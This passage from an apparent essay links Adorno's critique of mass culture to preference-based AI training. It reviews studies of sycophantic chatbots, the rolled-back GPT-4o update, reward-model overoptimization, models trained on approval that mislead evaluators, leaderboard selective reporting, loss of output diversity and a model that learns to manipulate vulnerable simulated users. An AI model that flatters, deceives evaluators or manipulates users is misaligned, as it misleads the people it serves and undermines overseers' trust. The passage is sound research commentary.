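| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The flattering review scores higher than the honest one once the weight passes about 44%. Two changes that each raised the effective weight by 25 points would pass a test separately, but together they would make the flattering review score higher. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, so nobody outside the company can tell how close this example is to what happened.

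Before OpenAI launched the update, some of its expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the users and later described this as the wrong call. The user trial was a partly circular check, because the company had also trained the model on users' approval.

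OpenAI's account is weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings caused the flattery. The company called it an early assessment, and it did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward to see whether the flattery went away. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also seemed to make it more sycophantic. But the case shows that a company can follow its users' ratings and end up with a model it has to withdraw.

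Adorno would have asked where users' liking for flattery came from, but OpenAI would have had the same trouble even if people were born with it.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised poems, arguments and math solutions more when the user claimed to have written or liked them. They also gave in easily when users questioned their answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

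To find out whether human ratings could be responsible, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had compared. GPT-4 labeled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model then predicted people's choices from these labels. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though people also tended to choose the more truthful answer. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

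Training can turn a six-point preference into a much larger one. Suppose a model gives agreeable and critical answers equally often, and people choose the agreeable one 56% of the time. The reward model then scores agreeable answers higher by ln(56/44), or about 0.24. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, whose size is β. The model that scores best after this penalty has its original odds of giving an agreeable answer multiplied by e^(0.24/β). If β is 1, the trained model agrees 56% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds become about 11 to 1, and it agrees 92% of the time.

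The example assumes that the answers differ in nothing else. In practice the reward for truthfulness works against sycophancy, which may be why some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased when Sharma and colleagues optimized answers with the reward model for Claude 2. The model was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the ratings can't have been the only cause.

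In another test, crowdworkers compared two replies to a user who held a false belief. One reply explained the mistake, and the other agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They had no internet access and did not hold the false belief themselves, so when they chose the false reply, it was probably more often because they had the facts wrong than because they enjoyed the flattery. Claude 2's reward model did no better, and for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher almost half the time.

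The latest evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement varies a lot. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They had an AI grader judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Their three sets of human choices came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena (a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers) and Community Alignment (a project that recruited raters in five countries).

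| Source of the choices | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference | Difference when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the rest of the comparisons, both answers agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, which weakens the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is large, and of the three sources, Chatbot Arena is the most like ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because visitors judge answers to their own questions. Someone who has just described a quarrel with a sister has more reason than a crowdworker to enjoy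 being told "you were right". This is only a guess at why the figure is large, since the sources also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers.

If the guess is right, a company could reduce the problem by getting ratings from people who have no stake in the answer. It wouldn't need a theory of how society formed anyone's tastes.

### Confidence hides mistakes

Raters can also prefer a worse answer because it sounds better. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers score the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, and another group mark errors in the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered a score the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, presumably because people have to look up the facts to notice them.

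The researchers then told the models to write either cautiously or assertively, hid these instructions from the crowdworkers, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

Raters also found it hard to judge one quality at a time. When Hosking and colleagues included an answer to a different question, raters marked it as less factual as well as irrelevant. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other ratings, much as radio listeners' enjoyment of an act carried over to the applause after it.

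Assertiveness correlated with the quality score at .68. Good answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't show that a confident tone caused the higher scores. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models of the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and it comes from only one model.

Adorno knew this weakness from his lecture on Schubert, when a listener told him he would have been easier to believe in costume. The crowdworkers' errors have a simple explanation, which is that checking facts takes more effort than noticing tone. Adorno might have said that radio taught people to trust an authoritative voice, which may be true but isn't needed to explain the errors.

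### Pushing a reward model too far

Even with perfect raters, training could still go wrong, because the reward model only approximates their judgments. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, who would have cost too much, and trained smaller reward models to copy its judgments. They then optimized a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's scores for the same answers rose at first and then fell.

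Suppose an answer's real quality is 4x − x², where x is the number of paragraphs of explanation. Quality is then 3 for one paragraph, 4 for two, 3 for three and 0 for four. A reward model trained mostly on answers of up to one paragraph might learn that every paragraph is worth 3 points. Its score is correct for one paragraph, and adding a second to raise the score still improves the answer. But it gives four paragraphs 12 points when their real quality is 0. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

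In Gao's main comparison, a large reward model scored the answers instead of people. It had learned from people's preferences, but the researchers treated its scores as the true quality. The fall in those scores came from optimizing for imperfect copies of the model. That could happen wherever the preferences came from, so this failure doesn't depend on Adorno's claim that society produces people's likes.

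A worse possibility is that training makes answers better at fooling people, and not just the reward model. The best-known evidence for this is now in doubt. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check a model's answers before and after training. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. In another, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a computer program, and they could run it. Approval went up, but the answers were hardly more often correct:

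| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote.

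But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the experiment. The software cut some of the material short before the model saw it, including about 35% of the programming prompts. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model that can't see what it needs to answer correctly would naturally learn to be persuasive instead. They fixed the bugs and reran the reading task with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model. This time training greatly improved accuracy and didn't teach the model to mislead.

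Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments, so the other two could still hold up, though the programming one had similar bugs. They also say they aren't questioning the general claim that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original result still supports a narrower claim, that training on approval can improve the appearance of a model's answers when the model has no way of improving their substance. Developers may run into this again whenever they ask a model for something beyond its ability.

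### Users who like being told they are right

In the experiments so far, raters mostly approved of bad answers because they had missed something. But people can also know exactly what they like and be worse off for getting it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

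Then 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model, taking eight turns. Half of them got a model that supported what they had done, and half got one that criticized it. Compared with the second group, people who had talked to the supportive model:

- felt 25% more strongly that they had been in the right
- were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship
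- rated the answers 9% higher in quality
- were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again.

Two further experiments with 1,605 people and invented conflicts gave similar results. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had been criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been supported. People trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but it still influenced them. They also didn't notice the bias. In an earlier version of the study, Cheng and colleagues report that people described the flattering model as objective about as often as the critical one.

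The comparison exaggerates the case against supportive models, though. The researchers had instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would rate such an adviser lower, and some participants had probably done nothing wrong. The researchers left out a neutral model because people often took neutral replies as approval. So the experiments show that people prefer flattery to condemnation, but not that they prefer it to tactful honesty. The researchers also measured people's intentions right after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they apologized later.

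Still, this is the hardest case for anyone who wants to train on ratings, because better fact-checking wouldn't fix it. The users accurately reported their opinion of the answer. Similarly, students using the classroom version of the program analyzer could signal that they were getting what they wanted without having learned anything. A critic who calls the ratings misleading has to say that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. Most people who have been given good advice they didn't like would accept that claim. Adorno believed it too, but it's different from his theory that industry creates people's wants.

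### Winning the public vote

AI companies also compete for approval in public. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena works. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one. The website turns the votes into a score like a chess rating. Hiding the models' names is a good precaution because it stops people from voting for a company because it is famous, as *Down Beat* readers may have done with bandleaders. But companies can still adapt their models to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site. If a confident style misleads visitors, as it misled Hosking's crowdworkers, a model can rise in the ranking without giving more accurate answers.

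*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives stronger evidence for a different problem, selective reporting. Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

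Some of this gain comes from luck. Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of one model, and chance moves each copy's score with a standard deviation of 20 points. On average, the highest score will be about 31 points too high. A song publisher could seem skilled in the same way by advertising one hit and not mentioning nine flops. If the versions differ in quality, the company will also tend to pick a better one, so part of the gain is deserved. But it's unfair to compare the company's best score with that of a rival that entered only one version.

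Such a ranking would be wrong even if every vote were honest, well informed and free of industry influence, because the companies decided which results to publish. The obvious remedy is to publish the score of every version.

### Sycophancy without ratings

Sycophancy can arise without anyone rating an answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a friendlier tone, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models to imitate them. On questions about medicine, general knowledge and conspiracy theories, the warmer models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer and to almost 12 when the user sounded sad. Three models trained on blunt rewrites of the same replies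 did about as well as before or better.

The most likely explanation is that the models had learned from human writing that friendly people avoid contradicting others. A company that wants a friendly chatbot could therefore get a sycophantic one even if it never collected any thumbs-up ratings. The cause here is still social, but it comes from how people talk to each other and doesn't need an industry to create it.

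A model can also become more sycophantic after training, when it gets information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited unjustified agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of unjustified agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

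Without a profile, the rates ranged from 0.18% to almost 48%. The models dated from 2024 to early 2026, and companies have since released newer ones. The range is still more informative than the average because it indicates that developers can train a model that hardly ever agrees when it shouldn't, at least on a test like this. The results don't show which training method made the difference.

### Which remedies work?

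The simplest remedy is to give raters better instructions. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise definitions, several examples and a trained group of raters, but they didn't test this. Results from the program analyzer give some reason to doubt that instructions would help, because changing them barely affected which buttons people pressed. Instructions might work better for checking facts, which is a clearer task than separating liking from interest.

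Expert raters know more, but they also run out of time. Even before the model was trained to win approval, Wen's experienced readers misjudged more than 40% of its answers, despite earning twice as much for each correct judgment. Experts also help only if developers act on their concerns. OpenAI released GPT-4o even though its testers noticed that it felt wrong. The company has since promised to block a launch over such concerns even when users' ratings look good.

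An AI judge can score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, but those criteria depend on who writes them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write rubrics for 20 values that sound good, such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers trained a small model with each rubric, and again with one that favored the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, unjustified agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics that promoted the values and 36.9% with their opposites. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.9%.

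These differences are small, especially since the researchers had chosen values likely to cause trouble. With values they picked at random, the effect went in both directions. So a careless rubric can do some harm, but even rubrics that favored the opposite of supportiveness or harmony reduced sycophancy by only about one point. Those rubrics weren't written specifically to punish false agreement, and one that was might work better.

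Written principles have a mixed record as well. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o. A principle has no effect unless it changes the reward or the decision to release a model. Sharma and colleagues tried changing the reward by adding a request for truthful answers to the text that Claude 2's reward model scored. They then asked a model to write 4,096 sycophantic replies to each misconception and had the reward model pick the best. Adding the request helped somewhat. Without it, about 75% of the picks for the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. Even a perfect judge of truth would have picked sycophantic replies about 25% of the time, because for some misconceptions none of the replies was truthful.

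The most promising remedy is to check answers without relying on people's approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the model became more accurate and misled people far less. The bugs in their other experiments make this result less certain, but it's what one would expect. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy before each launch. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that such a test is feasible. Their AI grader agreed with human judges on about 92% of examples.

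But somebody has to decide what counts as correct. That's easy for a sum or a computer program, and possible for many factual claims. It's much harder for advice about a quarrel, where Cheng and colleagues had to rely on Reddit votes. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction may help, because someone who loses a friend after following flattering advice might rate it lower a month later. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a user who never learns that the advice was bad will go on liking it.

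### Should preferences be the target at all?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences are the wrong target even when people report them accurately. Carroll is also one of the three critics of Wen's experiment, so his objection to preferences doesn't depend on that experiment.

They first argue that a preference leaves out the values behind it. A user who prefers a gentle review of her novel might care about encouragement, or she might think the harsh review was unfair. A reward model trained only on her choice can't distinguish these reasons, and it will go wrong when they conflict. The analyzer team interviewed listeners for much the same reason.

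They also doubt that everything people value fits on one scale. A person choosing between a career abroad and caring for a parent may think neither is better without thinking they are equal. If the two were exactly equal, a small raise would settle the choice, but for this person it wouldn't. A reward model has to give each option a number, so either one scores higher or both score the same.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI model should instead meet standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. This fits how people judge many human professionals. A teacher grading an essay doesn't look for the grade the student would like best, and a doctor who prescribes whatever patients ask for is a bad doctor even if they all come back. The proposal also better explains what was wrong with the GPT-4o update. *Helpful, harmless, honest? Sociotechnical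 limits of AI alignment and safety through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström et al., 2025) describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken to an extreme, because assuming that the user is right makes a model seem more helpful. A standard for good assistants could rule out sycophancy even if many users gave it a thumbs up.

It is hard to settle who should write the standard. Adorno's critics suspected him of wanting to decide for everyone what was worth hearing, and an AI company with a list of principles could impose its judgment on far more people. Negotiation is meant to prevent this, but hundreds of millions of users can't all take part directly. In practice, somebody would have to ask them what they want, which means collecting preferences again.

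But they would be preferences of a different kind. A user may press thumbs up on a flattering review of his business plan and still agree, when asked in general, that ChatGPT should point out serious mistakes in business plans. Lazarsfeld could have measured both opinions with a questionnaire. When the two conflict, the company has to decide which to follow, and it can't learn which matters more by counting how many people hold each.

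## Do human ratings push AI output towards the familiar?

Adorno thought people often like a song because they recognize it. Something similar seems to happen when people rate AI writing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to prefer text that resembles what people usually write, even when a less typical answer is just as correct. They call this typicality bias and think it helps explain why a trained model keeps telling the same joke or story.

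In one of their examples, a model wrote three versions of a short story that had to begin "Without a goodbye". In each version, a woman called Elara vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold.

### A bonus for typical text

Zhang and colleagues treat a rating as true quality plus a bonus for familiar text, with some random noise:

rating = true quality + α × ln(probability of the text)

The probability comes from a base model, a language model trained only to continue existing text. Text that resembles much of its training data gets a high probability, so Zhang and colleagues use the probability as a stand-in for how typical the text is. The size of the bonus depends on α, and if α is zero, raters don't care whether an answer is typical.

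To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each plus or minus 0.07.

Most other datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so for those the researchers counted how often people had chosen the more probable answer. People did so in about 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

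The bias is probably real, but these numbers may exaggerate it. Two equally correct answers can differ in how clearly they are written. A base model will usually assign the clearer one a higher probability, so some of the "bonus" may be people's sensible preference for good writing. The simple count is even weaker evidence, since it doesn't control for mistakes.

The result also supports only part of what Adorno believed. The raters presumably hadn't read these exact answers before, so the bias is less like plugging than like standardization, where a new song sounds familiar because it follows the usual pattern. Zhang and colleagues explain the bias with psychological research, including work on mere exposure, but they didn't vary how often raters had seen such text. Their formula also keeps a separate term for quality, which would add little if liking were almost the same thing as recognition.

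### How the bonus narrows a model's output

Training amplifies this bonus much as it amplifies raters' slight preference for agreement. With a drift penalty of size β, the model that scores best gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(rating/β). The typicality bonus in the rating then works out as the original probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying the two gives, for answers of equal quality:

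new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose a base model knows three equally funny jokes about coffee, and β is 0.1:

| α | Exponent | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% |

Jokes B and C almost disappear, although nobody thinks they are worse. The effect is strongest where many answers are equally good, as with jokes and poems. In arithmetic, whether an answer is right would usually matter much more than whether it is familiar.

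The table shouldn't be taken as a prediction for a real model. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per word or word fragment, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their estimate of 0.57 can't be used in it directly.

### How much of the narrowing comes from ratings?

Researchers had already linked preference training to less varied output. According to *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained with RLHF gave less varied answers than models that had only imitated example answers. This was true both when a model answered the same prompt repeatedly and when it answered different prompts.

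But Zhang's own results show that ratings aren't the only cause. Zhang measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. On a scale where 100% is the maximum, the base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after the model learned to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. Preference training roughly halved the remaining variety, but imitation had already removed more than twice as much.

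Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the amount lost at each stage depends heavily on the training data. They followed two versions of another open model, Olmo 3, across 15 tasks. The losses here are percentages of the base model's variety:

| Version | Lost during imitation | Lost in preference training | Left after all training |
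|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 62% | 4% | 38% |
| Instruct | 38% | 23% | 34% |

A final stage of reinforcement learning made a small difference in each case. The Think version had learned from the worked answers of only two other AI models, which probably explains why it lost so much so early. AI models also produced or judged much of Olmo's preference data, so these figures are weak evidence about human raters.

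The name Elara may not owe its popularity to ratings either. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma models tend to use Elara, while other models tend to use Elias. It cites a study that traced one model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its training data. A model trained on thousands of such stories can pick up the habit without human ratings.

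Training does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the text it is supposed to match, and that further training can correct either too much variety or too little.

Image models provide more direct evidence against preference rewards. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a user study that compared the image model FLUX with versions trained to score well on such rewards. When people judged variety of tone, they chose the original 26.7% of the time and two of the trained versions 7.7% and 10.3%. The paper also offers a training method that avoids much of the loss, so preference training doesn't have to have this effect.

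Losing some variety is also useful. Karouzos and colleagues point out that some of the lost answers are wrong. In creative writing, Olmo's base model produced the equivalent of about seven distinct stories per prompt, and the trained versions produced fewer than three, but an AI judge preferred the trained versions' stories more than 97% of the time. Someone who wants one good story is better off with the trained model, though they may never learn that thousands of other people got nearly the same one.

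That AI judge may also favor the familiar, though. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that AI judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. In the paper's own experiments, training made a model's writing more predictable but barely changed its preferences as a judge. Replacing human raters with AI ones probably won't get rid of typicality bias.

### "Time is a river"

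If every company's model leans towards typical answers, different models' answers should also resemble each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79% of the requests, the average similarity between one model's own answers was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

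Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Most answers used a river, and a smaller group used a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think this evidence is much weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores only with those for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which are obviously very different. Schaeffer and colleagues instead took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% in the original study. Some of the sameness is therefore real, but much of it comes from answering the same question.

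They also found that time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried. When they repeated the experiment with newer models, 80.5% of the answers still mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody had checked how often people today would do so if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot, but dropped it because they suspected that most of the "human" answers came from AI.

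Jiang and colleagues do not establish what causes the sameness, but they tested how well reward models match human ratings. They had 25 people rate each answer or compare each pair, which produced 31,250 judgments. The models' scores matched the average human rating less well when raters disagreed or when the answers were about equally good.

Some of this is expected, because any scoring method will look worse when all the answers are about equally good and there is little difference left to predict. But training still acts on the small differences the reward model assigns. When people are split or indifferent, a slight bonus for typical text could decide which answer training reinforces.

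### When people prefer the unexpected

Raters don't always choose the familiar option. *What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 people, from middle-school students to literature experts, saw a passage with two suitable quotations and were asked which they would use if they were the author. They chose the more novel quotation in 78% of comparisons and the other in 17%, with no clear preference in the rest. The researchers were testing their own system for finding quotations and used their own measure of novelty, but the difference is large.

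*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found a weaker effect in other writing. Novelty helped explain which passages experts preferred. It also seemed to make ordinary readers slightly more likely to choose a passage, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

These findings conflict with Zhang's less than they seem to, because people's taste for typical text probably depends on the task. A writer choosing a quotation wants to avoid the one everybody uses, but someone asking how to clean a coffee machine has no reason to want an unusual answer. If taste does vary this way, a company that trains one reward model on all kinds of requests could end up rewarding typical poems because people prefer typical answers to practical questions.

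The trained models also keep some of the variety. Zhang and colleagues recovered part of it by asking for five jokes with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. With Tulu 3 after preference training, it preserved about two-thirds of the base model's variety, compared with less than a quarter for an ordinary request.

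People noticed the difference too. They rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Ask for one | Ask for several | Ask for several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, simply asking for several did nearly all the work. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

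Schaeffer and colleagues got more mixed results from rewording the request. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase. About twice as many answers were impossible to classify, and those may have been strange without being new.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the problem alone. That seems too strong, because they only tested turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning and didn't test asking it for variety.

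### Twenty seconds of music

In music, AI developers now collect likes much as Lazarsfeld and Stanton did. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) was the first music generator trained on listeners' preferences at a large scale. Visitors to a Google website typed a description such as "upbeat workout music", heard two 20-second clips, and could give a trophy to the one they preferred. They got no instructions about what to listen for. Their choices produced 300,000 comparisons.

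The trophies were hard to predict. A reward model trained on them picked the winner 60% of the time, and when the researchers judged 156 pairs themselves, they agreed with the users at the same rate. The clip that better matched the description won only 51.6% of the time, and the one with better sound quality won 53.3%, so neither explains much. With only three to five seconds of each clip, the reward model was still right about 56% of the time, keeping more than half of its advantage over guessing.

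Cideron and colleagues think the rest of the preference has a lot to do with musicality, while Adorno would have suspected recognition. Their data can't separate the two, but a researcher could try to do so by measuring how typical each clip is and checking whether typical clips won more trophies, as Zhang and colleagues did with text. Adorno would also have objected to how short the clips were. A thirty-two-bar chorus at a moderate tempo takes about a minute, so these listeners didn't hear a whole one.

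Experienced listeners preferred the version trained on the trophies to the original 74% of the time, not counting ties. But a version trained on automatic measures of sound quality and fit to the description won 83% of the time, and combining both methods raised this to 87%. The researchers had asked these listeners to consider quality and fit, which slightly favors the automatic measures. These percentages also don't measure whether the music became more alike, since a model that played everyone the same very good song could win all its comparisons.

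*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) is a counterpart to Chatbot Arena for music generators. Visitors describe some music, hear two tracks and vote for one, a tie or "both are bad", which a choice between two tracks wouldn't let them say. The site records when they play or pause each track. It also lets them explain their choice in writing, which is closer to Stanton's practice of asking for reasons than most AI ratings are. But people can vote after only four seconds of each track, and Kim and colleagues expect mostly Americans and AI enthusiasts to take part.

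Other developers rely on music experts. According to the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), experts ranked candidates in groups of four for melody, harmony, singing and fit to the request. The developers then trained their model on about 2,000 pairs, each made up of the two candidates furthest apart in a group. Adorno might have preferred this method to the trophies. It could still favor conventional music, since experts also find some patterns more familiar than others.

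Recent results on variety in music are mixed. *TuneJury* (2026) tested a score that predicts listeners' preferences. When researchers used it to pick the best of 32 candidates, the picks were more varied than when they chose from fewer. But without a safeguard for variety, repeated rounds of training on the highest-scoring pieces gave worse results than a single round. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) found a clearer loss of variety. A model that accompanied live musicians became less varied when its training rewarded harmony, and adding a reward from a second, opposing model restored the variety. The harmony reward didn't use anyone's likes, so the narrowing came from optimizing one score too hard. These studies don't establish that listeners' ratings make AI music more uniform, though the results for text and images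 make it plausible.

### Can a system change the taste that rates it?

This section has so far treated raters' tastes as fixed while the model changes. Adorno complained that radio changed its listeners too. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues study AI systems that can influence the preferences they have to satisfy.

Suppose a listener rates swing songs 6 out of 10 and ballads 5, and a system has ten songs to play. Ten swing songs would total 60 points. Ten ballads would total 71 if she gave the first three 5 points each, then got used to ballads and gave the other seven 8 each. A system that maximizes its total rating will choose the ballads, although by her original taste they would total only 50.

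This isn't obviously wrong, because she now enjoys the ballads more than she ever enjoyed swing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of how a system should behave in such cases. Each definition either can allow influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be practical.

A system has an incentive to change a person's tastes only if that person rates it repeatedly over time. The contractors for InstructGPT rated separate answers, and MusicRL's users rated single pairs of clips, so neither model could accept a low rating today to get a better one next week. Such a model might still change people's tastes as a side effect, because so many people read or hear its output.

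Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model is trained directly on users' approval. The model reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, it learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to spot in an average score. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what this training can teach a model but not how often real people would fall for it. The model also exploited weaknesses that users already had, rather than giving them new tastes.

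*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to Adorno's view. In its mathematical model, people choose their favorites from an AI system's output, the next version learns from those favorites, and people's tastes move towards whatever the new version produces.

Here is a small example that follows their rules. A system makes 60% swing and 40% ballads. Listeners who hear one of each choose swing 73% of the time. After each round, the system copies the mix that listeners chose, and their taste moves halfway towards the new mix. In the last column, three-quarters of the training music comes from outside and is always half swing and half ballads:

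| Round | Share of swing, listeners' choices only | Share of swing, mostly outside music |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 71% | 55% |
| 2 | 84% | 54% |
| 3 | 96% | 53% |
| 4 | over 99% | 52% |

If ballads had started with the same advantage, they would have taken over instead. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". They prove that any item with a large enough head start can end up as the only one left, with everybody's taste adjusted to it. They also prove that a large enough share of outside data leads to the same mixed result whatever the system's starting point.

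This is roughly Adorno's theory of the hit song written as equations, and like the original it leaves open how quickly tastes actually change. Wei and colleagues tested their mathematics on image and text generators, not on people whose tastes were changing. They do cite studies in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions, so some change is likely. Their remedy also assumes that the outside data stays the same, which may not hold because human musicians listen to AI music too.

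*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting the influence directly, by capping how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with how they would have developed under a different system. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems that stick closely to past preferences could tie users to values that society is leaving behind.

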